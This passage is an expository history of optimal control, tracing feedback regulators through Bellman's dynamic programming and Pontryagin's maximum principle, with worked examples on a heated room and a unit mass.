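# How Bellman, Pontryagin and Kalman recast feedback regulation as cost minimization

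## What was a regulator's goal before optimal control?

A regulator is a device that holds a physical quantity near a chosen value. It might keep the water in a tank at one level, an engine at one speed or a room at one temperature. Optimal control is the branch of engineering mathematics that designs regulators and many other kinds of controllers by minimizing a cost function, which adds up over time whatever the designer wants less of. Richard Bellman at the RAND Corporation in California, Lev Pontryagin's group in Moscow and Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born engineer in the United States, developed it between about 1950 and 1964. Artificial intelligence researchers later stated goals in the same way but with the sign reversed, as a reward for an agent to maximize.

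Regulators are far older than optimal control theory. Macki (2002), in *A Brief Look at Control Theory Through Its History*, dates the first float valves, which controlled the flow of water into storage tanks, to about the third century BC. James Watt's steam engine governor, from the industrial age, has spinning balls that swing outward as the engine speeds up, closing the throttle. The makers of these devices plainly had a goal, which they could state without a cost function.

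### Setpoint, error and gain

If a homeowner runs the furnace for an hour each morning, afternoon and evening, and for twice as long in winter, that is open-loop control: the schedule is fixed in advance, regardless of how warm the house is. A thermostat that lights the furnace below 68°F and shuts it off above 72°F closes the loop, because the measured temperature now controls the furnace. Both examples come from *Theory of Servomechanisms* (James, Nichols and Phillips, 1947), a volume in the series that recorded the wartime work of MIT's Radiation Laboratory. The plant is the engineers' term for the physical system under control, here the house and its furnace. The setpoint is the temperature the regulator has to hold, the error is the measured temperature minus the setpoint, and feedback is the use of that error to drive the correction.

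A proportional regulator replaces the on–off switch with a unit that heats or cools in proportion to the error. A single number, the gain, sets how strongly it responds to an error. In a simplified room that loses no heat, suppose the controller reads the thermometer once an hour and then changes the temperature by the gain times the error, in the opposite direction. If the room starts 4 degrees too cold, the errors are as follows.

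| Gain | Start | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | −4 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2.5 | −4 | +6 | −9 | +13.5 | −20.25 |

With a gain of 1.5, the room temperature overshoots the setpoint every hour but still settles. With a gain above 2, each correction is more than twice the error, so the temperature ends the hour on the other side of the setpoint and further from it than it began. The correction is always in the right direction, but it is too large for a reading that is an hour old.

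Delay causes the same trouble in real machines. James and colleagues describe a ship whose rudder stays hard to port until the ship reaches its heading. The ship's angular momentum carries it past, the rudder goes hard to starboard, and the ship overshoots again. The swings may grow until the steering is wild. The remedy is to make the rudder angle proportional to the heading error and also dependent on how fast the error is changing, so that the rudder starts to oppose the swing before the ship reaches its heading.

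A low gain would avoid oscillation, but it is slow and inaccurate. The simplest machine that James and colleagues analyse is a motor that turns a shaft at a speed $K$ times the angle it still has to cover. After a sudden change in the commanded angle, the error shrinks to about 37 per cent of its initial value in $1/K$ seconds. If the command moves steadily at $B$ degrees a second, the shaft ends up trailing it by $B/K$ degrees. With $K = 5$ per second, a gun following a target at 10 degrees a second lags by 2 degrees, and doubling the gain halves the lag. With high gain, the designer also doesn't need the perfectly steady amplifier and motor that an open loop would require. This idealized motor is stable at any gain, but a motor with inertia oscillates before it settles once the gain passes a certain level, and the further lags of real amplifiers and gearing can make the oscillations grow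 without end.

### Purpose as control by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. By this definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully. A roulette wheel does not, because its designers wanted it purposeless, and neither does a clock, because its movement tends toward no final condition, even though people build it for a purpose.

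Rosenblueth and colleagues revived the old word teleology for purposeful behaviour that is guided by its error, the difference between the current state and the goal. The word had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. A homing torpedo needs no cause in the future, only a current signal from the target and a rudder that responds to the difference. A snake's strike at a frog is not guided this way, because it is over before the snake's eyes could correct it. They also drew on a fault that engineers knew in feedback machines. A machine that chases a moving light and overshoots will turn back too hard, overshoot again and finally miss. They thought this strikingly like a patient with cerebellar disease, whose hand swings more widely as he brings a glass of water to his mouth.

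The goal in this definition is a condition that is either met or not. The error measures how far the object is from the goal at each moment, but the definition gives no way to rank two torpedoes that both hit, one by a straight course and the other after weaving for a minute, and it doesn't account for fuel. It also depends on an observer's interpretation. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that it was "relatively vague" but kept it because they found the concept too useful to drop. The definition needs only a small extension to cover a thermostat, which has to keep the room at the set temperature as well as reach it.

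### What made one controller better than another

An engineer with two regulators that both hold their setpoints still has to choose between them. According to James and colleagues, engineers before the war usually used a mechanism that was adequate for the problem, and adequacy involved several criteria.

A regulator first had to be stable, with some margin. In 1932 Harry Nyquist published a stability test for feedback amplifiers that servo designers later adopted. The engineer cuts the feedback loop, sends in sine waves of every frequency, and records the size and delay of what comes back. Ordinarily, if some wave returns in step with the one sent in and larger than it, the closed loop will sustain its own oscillation. The test also gives two safety margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop goes unstable; the simplified room with gain 0.5 has a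 gain margin of 4. The phase margin is the extra delay, measured in degrees of a cycle, that the loop could tolerate. Engineers also looked at how the output responded to a sudden step in the command, including how soon it first reached its new value, how far it overshot, and how long it took to settle. Some jobs had further requirements. James and colleagues give the example of a gun director that must slew at 60 degrees a second, follow a target at up to 20, and creep without jerking at a hundredth of a degree a second.

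These qualities conflict. Graham and Lathrop (1953) showed this in *Synthesis of "Optimum" Transient Response*, a US Air Force report, using the standard second-order system, which behaves like a mass on a spring with a damper. The damping ratio $\zeta$ determines the shape of its response: at 0 the system oscillates forever, and at 1 it returns as fast as it can without overshooting. Lowering $\zeta$ between these values makes the system reach the target sooner but overshoot more, so no single value is best on both counts. Designers could improve one quality by sacrificing some of the other, but they had no common unit for comparing them. Graham and Lathrop complained that the idea of a desired output was "formulated rather loosely".

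James and colleagues write that it was common to specify a servo by its response at two frequencies and leave out its stability under large sudden inputs. Some servos built to such specifications were so unstable at high frequencies that they were almost useless.

### Squared error before Bellman

Designers were already using minimization before 1950. Fire control work in the Second World War had led them to seek the best possible servo rather than an adequate one, so they needed a way to measure performance. One of their problems was a radar antenna that had to track an aircraft automatically. The aircraft's echo fades irregularly, and the servo responds to both fading and real motion. If it responds quickly, it follows the fading, but if it responds slowly, it loses an aircraft that takes evasive action. Once designers had chosen a quantity to minimize, they could use calculus to find the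 best compromise.

A regulator's usual goal was to minimize the average squared error. Norbert Wiener based his theory of prediction on this measure. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 essay on purpose that Wiener co-wrote to his attempt with Bigelow to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Wiener's method uses the power of the signal and the noise at each frequency to find the weighting function that minimizes the mean squared error. This function sets how much each past moment of the input counts in the present output. Ralph Phillips, one of the editors of *Theory of Servomechanisms*, made the method easier to use on servos by fixing the form of the controller in advance and leaving only a parameter to adjust.

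Hall (1943), in *The analysis and synthesis of linear servomechanisms*, arrived at the criterion independently of Phillips, in a book whose wartime printing was restricted. Graham and Lathrop credit him with the version for a single disturbance that dies away, where the total replaces the average: the integral of the squared error over time. On the standard second-order system, with time measured in the system's own natural units, Hall's integral after a unit step comes to

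$$\int_0^\infty e^2\,dt = \zeta + \frac{1}{4\zeta},$$

which is smallest at $\zeta = 0.5$. Here was a single number and a definite best design. The winner, however, overshoots by about 16 per cent, because squaring punishes the large errors at the start far more than the small ones at the end. Most engineers preferred a damping ratio near 0.7, which overshoots by less than 5 per cent, and Hall's integral rates that only about 6 per cent worse than its own favourite.

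Graham and Lathrop tested eight such integrals. Because overshoots cancel undershoots in the plain integral of the error, which others had proposed, that integral is smallest at a damping ratio of $\zeta = 0$, where the system never stops oscillating. They settled on the integral of the absolute error multiplied by the elapsed time, which is smallest at about $\zeta = 0.7$ and also gave good-looking responses in more complicated systems. They already knew roughly what a good response looked like and rejected the integrals that favored something else, so the chosen integral was a stand-in for an engineer's judgement.

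James and colleagues justified squared error mainly by its mathematical convenience and granted that it gives too much weight to large momentary errors. An anti-aircraft gun that fires one or two wild shots and places the rest close does better than one that misses every shot by a moderate distance, but the second gun can have the lower mean squared error. They added that no better working criterion had yet been developed.

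By 1957 analytical design had a textbook, *Analytical design of linear feedback controls* (Newton, Gould and Kaiser, 1957). The word "analytical" distinguished the approach from cut-and-try design. In *A History of Analytic Feedback System Design*, Dorato (2002) reserves the word for methods that have a theorem on when a solution exists and an algorithm for computing it, and he includes mean-square control among them.

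Minimizing squared error alone sets no limit on effort. For the simple motor described earlier, the integral after a unit step is $1/(2K)$, which falls as the gain rises, so minimizing it would require infinite gain. In the radar problem, noise limited the gain. In many plants the limit is physical: a valve can open only so far, and an amplifier saturates. Linear theory assumes that twice the error brings twice the correction, which is false for a motor already at full torque, or when there is slack in the gears or static friction. Engineers had remedies for particular cases but no general method for finding the best controller of a constrained or nonlinear plant. Levine (1969) pointed out in the MIT doctoral thesis *Optimal Output-Feedback Controllers for Linear Systems* that the classical theory also did not cover linear plants whose properties change with time.

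A less obvious gap is that the best damping ratio depends on how the system starts. The value of 0.5 holds for a system that begins at rest, one unit from its setpoint. If the system begins at the setpoint with unit velocity, as after a knock, Hall's integral becomes $1/(4\zeta)$, which keeps falling as damping rises, so there is no best value. If it begins one unit away and moving at unit speed, the best value is about 0.71. Damping tuned to minimize squared error is therefore tuned for one kind of disturbance. Levine objected that the results of Newton and colleagues, and others like them, depend on the initial conditions and so are "not really feedback controls". This is a little harsh, because their loops were closed and responded to measurements, and only the claim to be optimal depended on the starting conditions. Wiener's averaging over random inputs avoids the problem, provided that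 the statistics of signal and noise stay constant.

The older work lacked the idea of the state, the smallest set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines the plant's future behaviour. For the mass on a spring, these are its position and velocity. Wiener's weighting function uses the whole past of the input, which the state summarizes in a few numbers. Kalman built on this idea in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960). He gave the name control law to a rule that computes the control action from the state, and he sought a control that minimizes the summed error from every initial state. He claimed that his results considerably improved the "conventional Wiener-Hall theory" for systems without noise. The central quantity in such a problem is the value function, the lowest total future cost attainable from each state, which Bellman had already shown how to compute.

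## How did Bellman turn feedback control into a decision problem?

Bellman came to the value function through military planning and only later applied it to regulators. In 1949 he was a tenured mathematician at Stanford, drawn to number theory, and was spending a second summer as a consultant at RAND, which did research for the US Air Force. In a passage of his autobiography reprinted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman credits a colleague, Ed Paxson, with suggesting he study multistage decision processes, in which each choice changes what later choices can achieve.

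In the summer of 1951 Bellman was working on how to use bombers and scarce atomic bombs against several targets over repeated strikes. The version he published has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a mining machine that may break beyond repair on any trip. The owner wants to mine as much gold as possible, on average, before the machine breaks. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, identifies the machine as the bomber, the mines as the targets and the gold as the damage.

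Suppose Anaconda holds 100 kilograms, and the machine has a 0.9 chance of surviving a trip and bringing out a fifth of the gold. Bonanza holds 200 kilograms, with a 0.6 chance of surviving and bringing out half. The expected gain from one trip is 18 kilograms at Anaconda and 60 at Bonanza. Bellman's solution, in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), is to divide each expected gain by the chance of losing the machine and go where the ratio is larger. Anaconda's ratio is 180 and Bonanza's is 150, so the machine goes to Anaconda first, although it will probably bring out less there. If it survives, Anaconda has 80 kilograms left, its ratio drops to 144, and the next trip is to Bonanza. Bellman's colleagues Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro showed with a counterexample that the rule fails in more complicated versions of the problem. Still, Bellman was struck that the solution was easiest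 to write as an instruction about what to do, given the gold remaining in each mine.

Klein describes several people who had made similar calculations before Bellman. Pierre Massé, a hydroelectric engineer in wartime France, had to decide how much water to release from the reservoirs each month to burn as little coal as possible over time. His rule, published in 1944, was to release more water whenever using it was worth more than the expected value of keeping it. Kenneth Arrow, Ted Harris and Jacob Marschak did something similar for stocks of spare parts in 1951, with US Navy funding. Bellman also acknowledged Abraham Wald, whose wartime inspection method took samples one at a time and decided after each whether to take another. Bellman's contribution was to see these as one class of problem and write the same kind of equation for all of them.

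Bellman called the subject dynamic programming. "Programming" was the military's word for planning and had nothing to do with computer code. In his autobiography he wrote that he chose the name in the autumn of 1950 to hide mathematical research from Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, who turned red at the word "research". He liked "dynamic" because nobody could use it as an insult, and he thought the full name was something "not even a Congressman could object to".

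Charles Wilson can't have been the reason Bellman chose the name "dynamic programming", because Wilson became Secretary of Defense in January 1953 and Bellman had already published *On the Theory of Dynamic Programming* in August 1952. Wilson may have been a reason to keep the name. Bellman published the story more than thirty years after the event and may have confused the two reasons.

### From a schedule to a rule

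The usual way to plan a series of steps was to solve for every decision at once. With ten options at each of 20 steps, that means finding the best of $10^{20}$ schedules. Bellman (1953), in *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, objected that this yields too much information. To act now, the planner needs only the present decision, as a function of the present state and the number of steps left. At the next step, the planner checks the new state and acts again.

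Bellman's term for a control law was "policy." He introduced a policy as a sequence of decisions, but the theory depends on treating it as a rule that gives a decision for each state.

Let $x$ be the state, $u$ the control action, and $c(x,u)$ the cost of each step. The value function $V(x,n)$ is the lowest total cost attainable from state $x$ with $n$ steps to go. Bellman's 1954 paper maximizes a return instead of minimizing a cost, but the two differ only in sign.

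To compute $V$, Bellman used what he called the principle of optimality, which says that after any first decision, the rest of an optimal policy must itself be optimal for the resulting state. For example, if the shortest route from Paris to Marseille goes through Lyon, its second part must be the shortest route from Lyon to Marseille, because otherwise a shorter second part would shorten the whole trip. When a colleague, Oliver Gross, objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman answered that it was "not even precise", and that a good principle should guide the intuition.

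The argument requires that costs add up and that the next state depend only on the present state, the present action and perhaps some fresh randomness. In *Dynamic Programming and Stochastic Control Processes*, Bellman (1958) argues that past errors add to the total cost but do not affect the best choices from now on. If the past does affect those choices, the designer has left something out of the state. Bellman's example is a plant whose random disturbances are correlated, so that a large one tends to follow another large one. The designer can fix this by including the latest disturbance in the state.

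The recursion follows directly. With $n+1$ steps to go, the controller picks $u$, pays $c(x,u)$ and arrives in a new state $x'$ with $n$ steps to go. From there the best it can do is $V(x',n)$. So

$$V(x, n+1) = \min_u \left[\, c(x,u) + V(x', n) \,\right], \qquad V(x,0) = 0.$$

The designer works backwards, starting with one step left, then two, and so on. If the state can take 100 values, 20 steps with ten options each require 20 × 100 × 10 = 20,000 additions and comparisons, far fewer than the $10^{20}$ possible schedules. For every state and every number of steps left, the designer also records which $u$ gave the minimum, and this record is the control law.

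### The simplified room as a decision problem

The simplified room from before loses no heat, and its controller changes the temperature once an hour. If $x$ is the error in degrees and $u$ is the change the controller makes, the error an hour later is $x' = x + u$. The cost for each hour is $x^2 + u^2$, where the first term penalizes being away from the setpoint and the second penalizes heating or cooling.

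With one hour to go, the best action is to do nothing, because a correction would cost something and pay off only after the accounting has ended. So $V(x,1) = x^2$. With two hours to go, the controller minimizes

$$x^2 + u^2 + (x+u)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -x/2$ and a total of $1.5x^2$. In general, if the value with $n$ hours to go is $P x^2$, then with one more hour the best action is $u = -\frac{P}{1+P}\,x$, and the new value is $\left(1 + \frac{P}{1+P}\right)x^2$.

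| Hours to go | Best gain | $P$, where the lowest cost is $P x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.615 | 1.615 |
| 5 | 0.618 | 1.618 |

As the horizon grows, $P$ tends to the positive solution of $P^2 = P + 1$, which is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the gain $P/(1+P)$ tends to about 0.618. A controller with a long time to run should therefore remove about 62 per cent of the error every hour. This is an ordinary proportional regulator, but the designer chose only the cost and calculated the gain from it.

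We can use the same cost to compare the gains tried earlier on this room. Over a long horizon, a fixed gain $k$ between 0 and 2 has a cost of $\frac{1+k^2}{k(2-k)}$ times $x^2$. A gain of 0.5 gives $1.67x^2$, only 3 per cent above the minimum. A gain of 1.5, which overshoots every hour, gives $4.33x^2$, and with a gain of 2.5 the cost grows without limit.

The value stays a multiple of $x^2$ at every step because the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic. The equation for $P$ is the simplest case of the Riccati equation, which also applies to plants with many state variables. Bellman recalled that he had noticed the equation's importance but published little on it because he was saving it for a doctoral student. He said the student never took it up, and Kalman and others published first.

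Bellman also had a method that starts from a rule someone already trusts, which he called approximation in policy space. The designer works out the long-run cost of that rule, substitutes it for $V$ on the right-hand side of the recursion, and repeats. Starting from the gain of 0.5, the multiple of $x^2$ goes from 1.667 to 1.625, 1.619 and 1.618. It never rises, so the designer can stop early with a rule at least as good as the first. Bellman thought this was the best use of practical experience, since an engineer can usually guess a sensible rule better than the value function.

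The recursion can handle limits on the control without any new idea, whereas the older theory had no general treatment of them. Suppose the heater can change the temperature by at most 1 degree an hour, and the room is 4 degrees too cold with two hours to go. Without the limit, the controller would raise the temperature by 2 degrees, for a total cost of 24. With the limit, it compares only the actions it can take and picks 1 degree, for a total cost of 26. The value function is no longer a multiple of $x^2$ everywhere, so it rarely has a simple formula, but a computer can still fill in the table. Bellman pointed out that limits make the search quicker, because they leave fewer actions to compare.

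### Why the answer is feedback

Over a long horizon, the rule $u = -0.618x$ and a fixed schedule can produce the same actions. If the room starts 4 degrees too cold, the rule raises the temperature by 2.47 degrees in the first hour, 0.94 in the second, 0.36 in the third, and so on. A homeowner could program the heater with those numbers in advance and use no thermometer. If the model of the room is exact, the schedule has the same cost as the rule.

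Suppose someone opens a window during the first hour and the room loses 3 degrees, so that it is about 4.5 degrees too cold instead of 1.5. The rule then adds 2.8 degrees and goes on removing the error. The schedule still adds 0.94, then 0.36, and leaves the room 3 degrees too cold permanently, at a cost of 9 every hour. The schedule comes from solving for one starting point, whereas the recursion has to solve for every state at every stage because the next state isn't known in advance. Its table therefore already contains the correction for a room that is 4.5 degrees too cold.

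Bellman had built his theory for decisions under chance, and when he took up control theory he first used the calculus of variations, the older mathematics for finding a best curve. He found that a small change in a problem could change the solution completely. One problem that interested him was how to return a system to equilibrium as fast as possible with a limited force. He eventually concluded that the solution he wanted was a policy, an instruction of the form "do this if you are in this part of the state space with this much time left", and that a policy was the mathematical form of what engineers called feedback control. He wrote that he should have seen this several years earlier.

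According to Klein, Bellman illustrated the difference between dynamic programming and the older method with a pursuer trying to catch a rabbit that runs along a straight line. The older method works out the whole curve of pursuit beforehand. With dynamic programming, the pursuer looks at the rabbit at each stage and heads in the best direction from where she is. If the rabbit runs at a known, constant speed, the two methods give the same path.

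### Continuous time

Most plants change continuously, and the recursion has a continuous form. Let the state change at the rate $dx/dt = f(x,u)$, let cost build up at the rate $c(x,u)$, and let $V(x,T)$ be the lowest cost attainable with time $T$ left. Over a short interval $\Delta$, the controller pays about $c(x,u)\Delta$ and moves to about $x + f(x,u)\Delta$. The recursion becomes

$$V(x,T+\Delta) \approx \min_u \left[\, c(x,u)\,\Delta + V\big(x + f(x,u)\Delta,\; T\big) \right].$$

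Subtracting $V(x,T)$ from both sides, dividing by $\Delta$ and letting $\Delta$ shrink to zero gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial T} = \min_u \left[\, c(x,u) + f(x,u)\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} \right].$$

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. Hamilton and Jacobi extended the calculus of variations in the nineteenth century. In words, the best action at any moment balances its immediate cost against how fast it moves the plant to states with a lower future cost. The left-hand side is how much an extra moment at the end of the run would add to the total cost.

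For the room with continuous heating, $f$ is $u$ and the cost rate is $x^2 + u^2$. Extending a long horizon adds no further cost because the error has already died away, so the left-hand side is zero. The solution is $V = x^2$ with $u = -x$. Substituting these gives $x^2 + x^2 - 2x^2 = 0$. With time in hours, the error falls to 37 per cent of its starting value in an hour, close to the 38 per cent that the hourly controller leaves.

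Bellman called his derivation "formal". He assumed that the best control exists and that $V$ is smooth enough to differentiate, and left the conditions for both to other work. From the equation he recovered the classical equation of the calculus of variations, which supports the claim that dynamic programming covers the older theory. The classical method gives the control as a function of time, whereas Bellman's gives it as a function of the state and the time left.

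### Noise and learning

By the end of the 1950s Bellman was applying dynamic programming to control in general, often with Robert Kalaba, also at RAND. In *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) assumed that a feedback control process is a multistage decision process. They applied dynamic programming to deterministic, stochastic and adaptive processes, and sought methods suited to fast digital computers.

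In a deterministic process, the state and the action determine what happens next, so feedback is only a way of computing the actions. Bellman and Kalaba (1959) acknowledged in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* that choosing all the actions at the start is equivalent in this case to choosing them stage by stage, and that the choice between the two is a matter of convenience.

In a stochastic process, an action determines only the probabilities of what comes next, so the controller minimizes the average cost. The recursion is the same except that the average of $V(x',n)$ replaces $V(x',n)$. Bellman and Kalaba stressed that choosing actions stage by stage and choosing them all in advance are equivalent here only in special cases. In the room example, suppose a random draught raises or lowers the temperature by one degree each hour, with equal chances. The best gain is still 0.618,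 and the rule's long-run average cost is 1.618 an hour. Under any schedule fixed in advance, the effects of the draughts accumulate, and after 100 hours the average squared error is at least 100.

In an adaptive process the controller doesn't know the probabilities either and has to learn them while it works. Bellman and Kalaba's example is a plant that receives a push of size 1 at some steps and none at others, where the chance $p$ of a push is unknown. The controller starts with a guess about $p$, expressed as a probability distribution, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each step. To do this it only needs to remember how many steps brought a push and how many did not. If it began by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely, then after three pushes in four steps it should estimate the chance of another at two thirds. The state now consists of three numbers, the plant's condition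 and the two counts, and the recursion runs on all three. Because the state includes what the controller knows, the recursion can weigh an action's effect on future knowledge as well as on the plant.

The recursion for learning assumes that the designer can supply a starting distribution and a rule for revising it. It is also practical only when a few numbers summarize everything the controller has learned. Otherwise the value function depends on an entire probability distribution, which Bellman and Kalaba acknowledged effectively rules out computation. According to their *On adaptive control processes*, a formula for the solution can occasionally be found by luck, but the solution usually has to be computed numerically. *Some aspects of adaptive control processes* (Kalaba, 1959) even considers a case in which the controller only partly knows its own objective.

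Bellman and Kalaba assumed for all three kinds of process that the controller can read the plant's state. Even their learning controller lacks only the probabilities. Klein cites Kalman, who later credited Bellman with the fundamental idea of control theory, that the control should be a function of the state, and added that in most practical cases some of the plant's internal variables can't be read directly. Bellman conceded in his autobiography that this kind of control theory also assumes a known objective, known cause and effect, and exact measurement, and that none of these always holds in the real world.

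### The curse of dimensionality

Bellman originally objected that schedules had too many dimensions, one for each decision. The recursion removes that problem, but the dimensions of the state create a similar one, which he called the curse of dimensionality. Unless the value function has a formula, as it does for the room, the designer has to store it as a table with an entry for every state.

With 100 grid values per variable, the table has 100 entries for one variable and 10,000 for two, such as the position and velocity of a mass on a spring. Bellman also estimated about $10^4$ numbers for two variables, and three times as many in practice, because the computer has to hold the old value function, the new one and the control law. He thought the largest machines of 1958 could manage this and that it would be routine within a few years.

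An aircraft in flight has at least six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. With 100 grid values for each, the table has $100^6 = 10^{12}$ entries. A computer processing a million states a second would need more than eleven days for a single step of the recursion and more than three years for a hundred steps. Each extra variable multiplies the work by 100, so a machine 100 times faster could handle only one more variable in the same time. A coarser grid of ten values per variable would reduce the table to a million entries, but each grid point would have to represent a wide range of positions and speeds.

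In *Dynamic programming and the computational solution of feedback design control problems* (1957), Bellman tried to reduce a class of control problems to sequences of functions of one or two variables, and he expected successive approximation to help with others. But in 1958 he put the practical limit of the straightforward method at plants with one or two state variables, with limited use beyond that.

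## What did Pontryagin's maximum principle add, and why was it not yet a regulator?

Bellman's recursion finds the best action for every state, but a pilot flying from one given position to another needs only the actions along one path. The maximum principle, which Pontryagin's group worked out in Moscow in 1955 and 1956, gives conditions that a single best path must satisfy. For an aircraft with six state variables, it replaces Bellman's table of $10^{12}$ entries with twelve differential equations.

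### The colonels' problem

Pontryagin was a leading topologist who had been blind since an explosion at about the age of 14. According to *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control* (Pesch and Plail, 2012), he turned to applied mathematics around 1952, partly under pressure from a director and the Communist Party organisation at the Steklov Institute, where he worked. He invited engineers to his seminar there, including Alexander Feldbaum, who was already working on how to control linear plants in the shortest time.

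In the early spring of 1955, two Air Force colonels brought the institute a problem about the best manoeuvres for an aircraft. Gamkrelidze (2003), in *Discovery of the Maximum Principle in Optimal Control*, recalls that it had five equations and three controls. Two of the controls had limits and entered the equations linearly, so the classical calculus of variations could not handle them. That method looks for a control setting where a small change in either direction leaves the cost unchanged. A control that enters linearly generally has no such setting, and its best value usually lies at a limit.

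Pontryagin said half-jokingly that his group would have to invent a new calculus of variations. He posed the general problem of moving a plant from one state to another in the least time, where the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x,u)$ and the control $u$ must stay within a set of permitted values. He found a first version of the answer during three sleepless nights, but it covered only controls that could vary freely in every direction. His young collaborator Gamkrelidze then studied second-order effects and found that a certain function of the control was at a local maximum along a typical best path. Pontryagin replaced the local maximum with the maximum over all permitted values, which extended the result to controls with limits. The group needed about another year for a full proof.

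### How the principle works

The principle describes a single path and adds a costate $p$, which has one number for each state variable. Where the value function is smooth, the costate is its slope, so each number measures how fast the remaining cost would rise if that state variable increased slightly at that moment.

With $c(x,u)$ again as the cost rate, the Hamiltonian is

$$H(x,p,u) = c(x,u) + p\,f(x,u).$$

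This adds what the controller pays now to the price of the change it is making in the state. If a path is optimal, a costate exists for it such that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,u), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x},$$

and at every instant $u$ gives the lowest $H$ of all the permitted values. Kalman, in *The Theory of Optimal Control and the Calculus of Variations* (1961), preferred this form because it fits the value function. Pontryagin defined $H$ with the opposite sign, so his control maximizes it, and hence the name.

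The condition on $u$ has a short informal argument. Suppose the controller replaces the optimal value $u$ with another permitted value $w$ for a very short time $\Delta$. The immediate cost changes by $[c(x,w)-c(x,u)]\Delta$. The state also shifts by $[f(x,w)-f(x,u)]\Delta$, which changes the later cost by $p$ times that amount. The total change is $[H(x,p,w)-H(x,p,u)]\Delta$. Since $u$ is optimal, this can't be negative, so no permitted $w$ gives a lower $H$. Because $w$ need not be close to $u$, the argument works for any limits on the control. Vladimir Boltyanskii, Pontryagin's assistant, invented these brief changes, which the group called needle variations. His rigorous proof was much more intricate, since the altered path still has to reach the target.

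The equation for $p$ tracks how much extra cost a small change in the state would still cause. As time passes, $p$ falls by the part of that extra cost already incurred, and it also changes as the plant magnifies or shrinks the original change in the state.

For the room with continuous heating, $f = u$ and $c = x^2+u^2$, so $H = x^2 + u^2 + pu$. This is lowest at $u = -p/2$, and the costate obeys $dp/dt = -2x$. If the room starts 4 degrees too cold and the costate starts at −8, the error shrinks as $-4e^{-t}$ and the costate as $-8e^{-t}$. So $u = -x$ at each moment, as Bellman's equation also requires.

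To find the costate's starting value of −8, the designer needs both the starting temperature and the requirement that the error die away by the end of the run. If the costate starts at −8.08, which is wrong by 1 per cent, the room is 2.9 degrees too warm after five hours, and the error keeps growing by a factor of about 2.7 every hour. Pesch and Plail note that Bellman criticised the calculus of variations because nobody at the time could solve two-ended problems of this kind for nonlinear plants.

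### Who found it first

Several people had parts of the principle earlier. In his 1952 doctoral thesis at Princeton, Donald Bushaw used intricate geometry to work out how to bring a mass on a spring to rest at its setpoint as fast as possible with a limited force. The problem had appeared in an American patent in the 1940s, and Kalman considered Bushaw's solution the first rigorous one. Bushaw remarked that the problem fell outside the classical theory. Weber (2013), in *session 9*, a post for his Cambridge course, quotes an obituary crediting Bushaw with starting modern optimal control, and adds that Feldbaum solved the problem at about the same time. The Institute of Control Sciences, in *Alexander A. Feldbaum*, credits Feldbaum with first explaining the general problem to Pontryagin's group.

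Magnus Hestenes came closer to the principle. In a 1950 RAND memorandum on minimum-time flight, he separated the state from the controls and showed that the angle of attack and the bank angle must maximize the Hamiltonian along the best path. But he assumed that the controls varied continuously and never reached their limits. Pesch and Plail suggest that his training in the Chicago school of the calculus of variations held him back, and that the Russians benefited from knowing less. That may be so, but the colonels' problem also forced the Russians to deal with limits on the controls, which Hestenes's example did not require.

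Hestenes later said that he had meant to publish properly and did so about 15 years afterwards. At RAND, Rufus Isaacs had a more general principle that covered two opponents, and he and Bellman argued over priority. Pesch traces the distinction between state and control, and much of the rest, to the Greek mathematician Constantin Carathéodory, some two decades before Pontryagin. Gamkrelidze (2010), in *The Pontryagin derivative in optimal control*, maintains that Pontryagin took the first steps "from scratch". Both can be right, because Pontryagin could have taken those steps without knowing Carathéodory's work.

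Members of the Moscow group also quarrelled among themselves over credit. Their first paper, in 1956, stated that a control satisfying the conditions was optimal, at least compared with nearby paths. Gamkrelidze proved a result of this kind for linear plants. In 1958 Boltyanskii showed that, in general, an optimal control satisfies the conditions, but a control that satisfies them may not be optimal. He regarded this version as his own. He told Pesch and Plail that Pontryagin had hampered its publication and that he had been obliged to name it after Pontryagin.

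Some mathematicians thought the maximum principle a minor addition to the calculus of variations, and it had a cool reception at their international congress in 1958. The control theorists Sussmann and Willems argued in 1997 that Karl Weierstrass had essentially proved the maximum condition for the classical problem in the nineteenth century, in a notation that obscured how general it was. They still considered optimal control a richer subject. The classical theory mostly compares all curves between two points, and its interesting features come from the cost. In a least-time problem the cost is simply 1 per second, so the interest lies in what the plant can do.

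### The fastest stop

Take a unit mass on a frictionless track, with position $y$ and velocity $v$, and a force $u$ that can't exceed 1 in either direction. The task is to bring it to rest at $y=0$ in the least time. Then $c=1$, and with one costate for position and one for velocity,

$$H = 1 + p_1 v + p_2 u.$$

Only the last term contains $u$, so $H$ is lowest when the force is at its limit and opposite in sign to $p_2$. Control that is always at one limit or the other is called bang-bang control.

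The costate equations are $dp_1/dt = 0$ and $dp_2/dt = -p_1$, so $p_1$ is constant and $p_2$ is linear in time. $p_2$ cannot be zero throughout, because then $p_1$ would also be zero and $H$ would be 1, whereas the principle requires $H=0$ along the whole path when the finishing time is free. So $p_2$ crosses zero at most once, and the force switches at most once.

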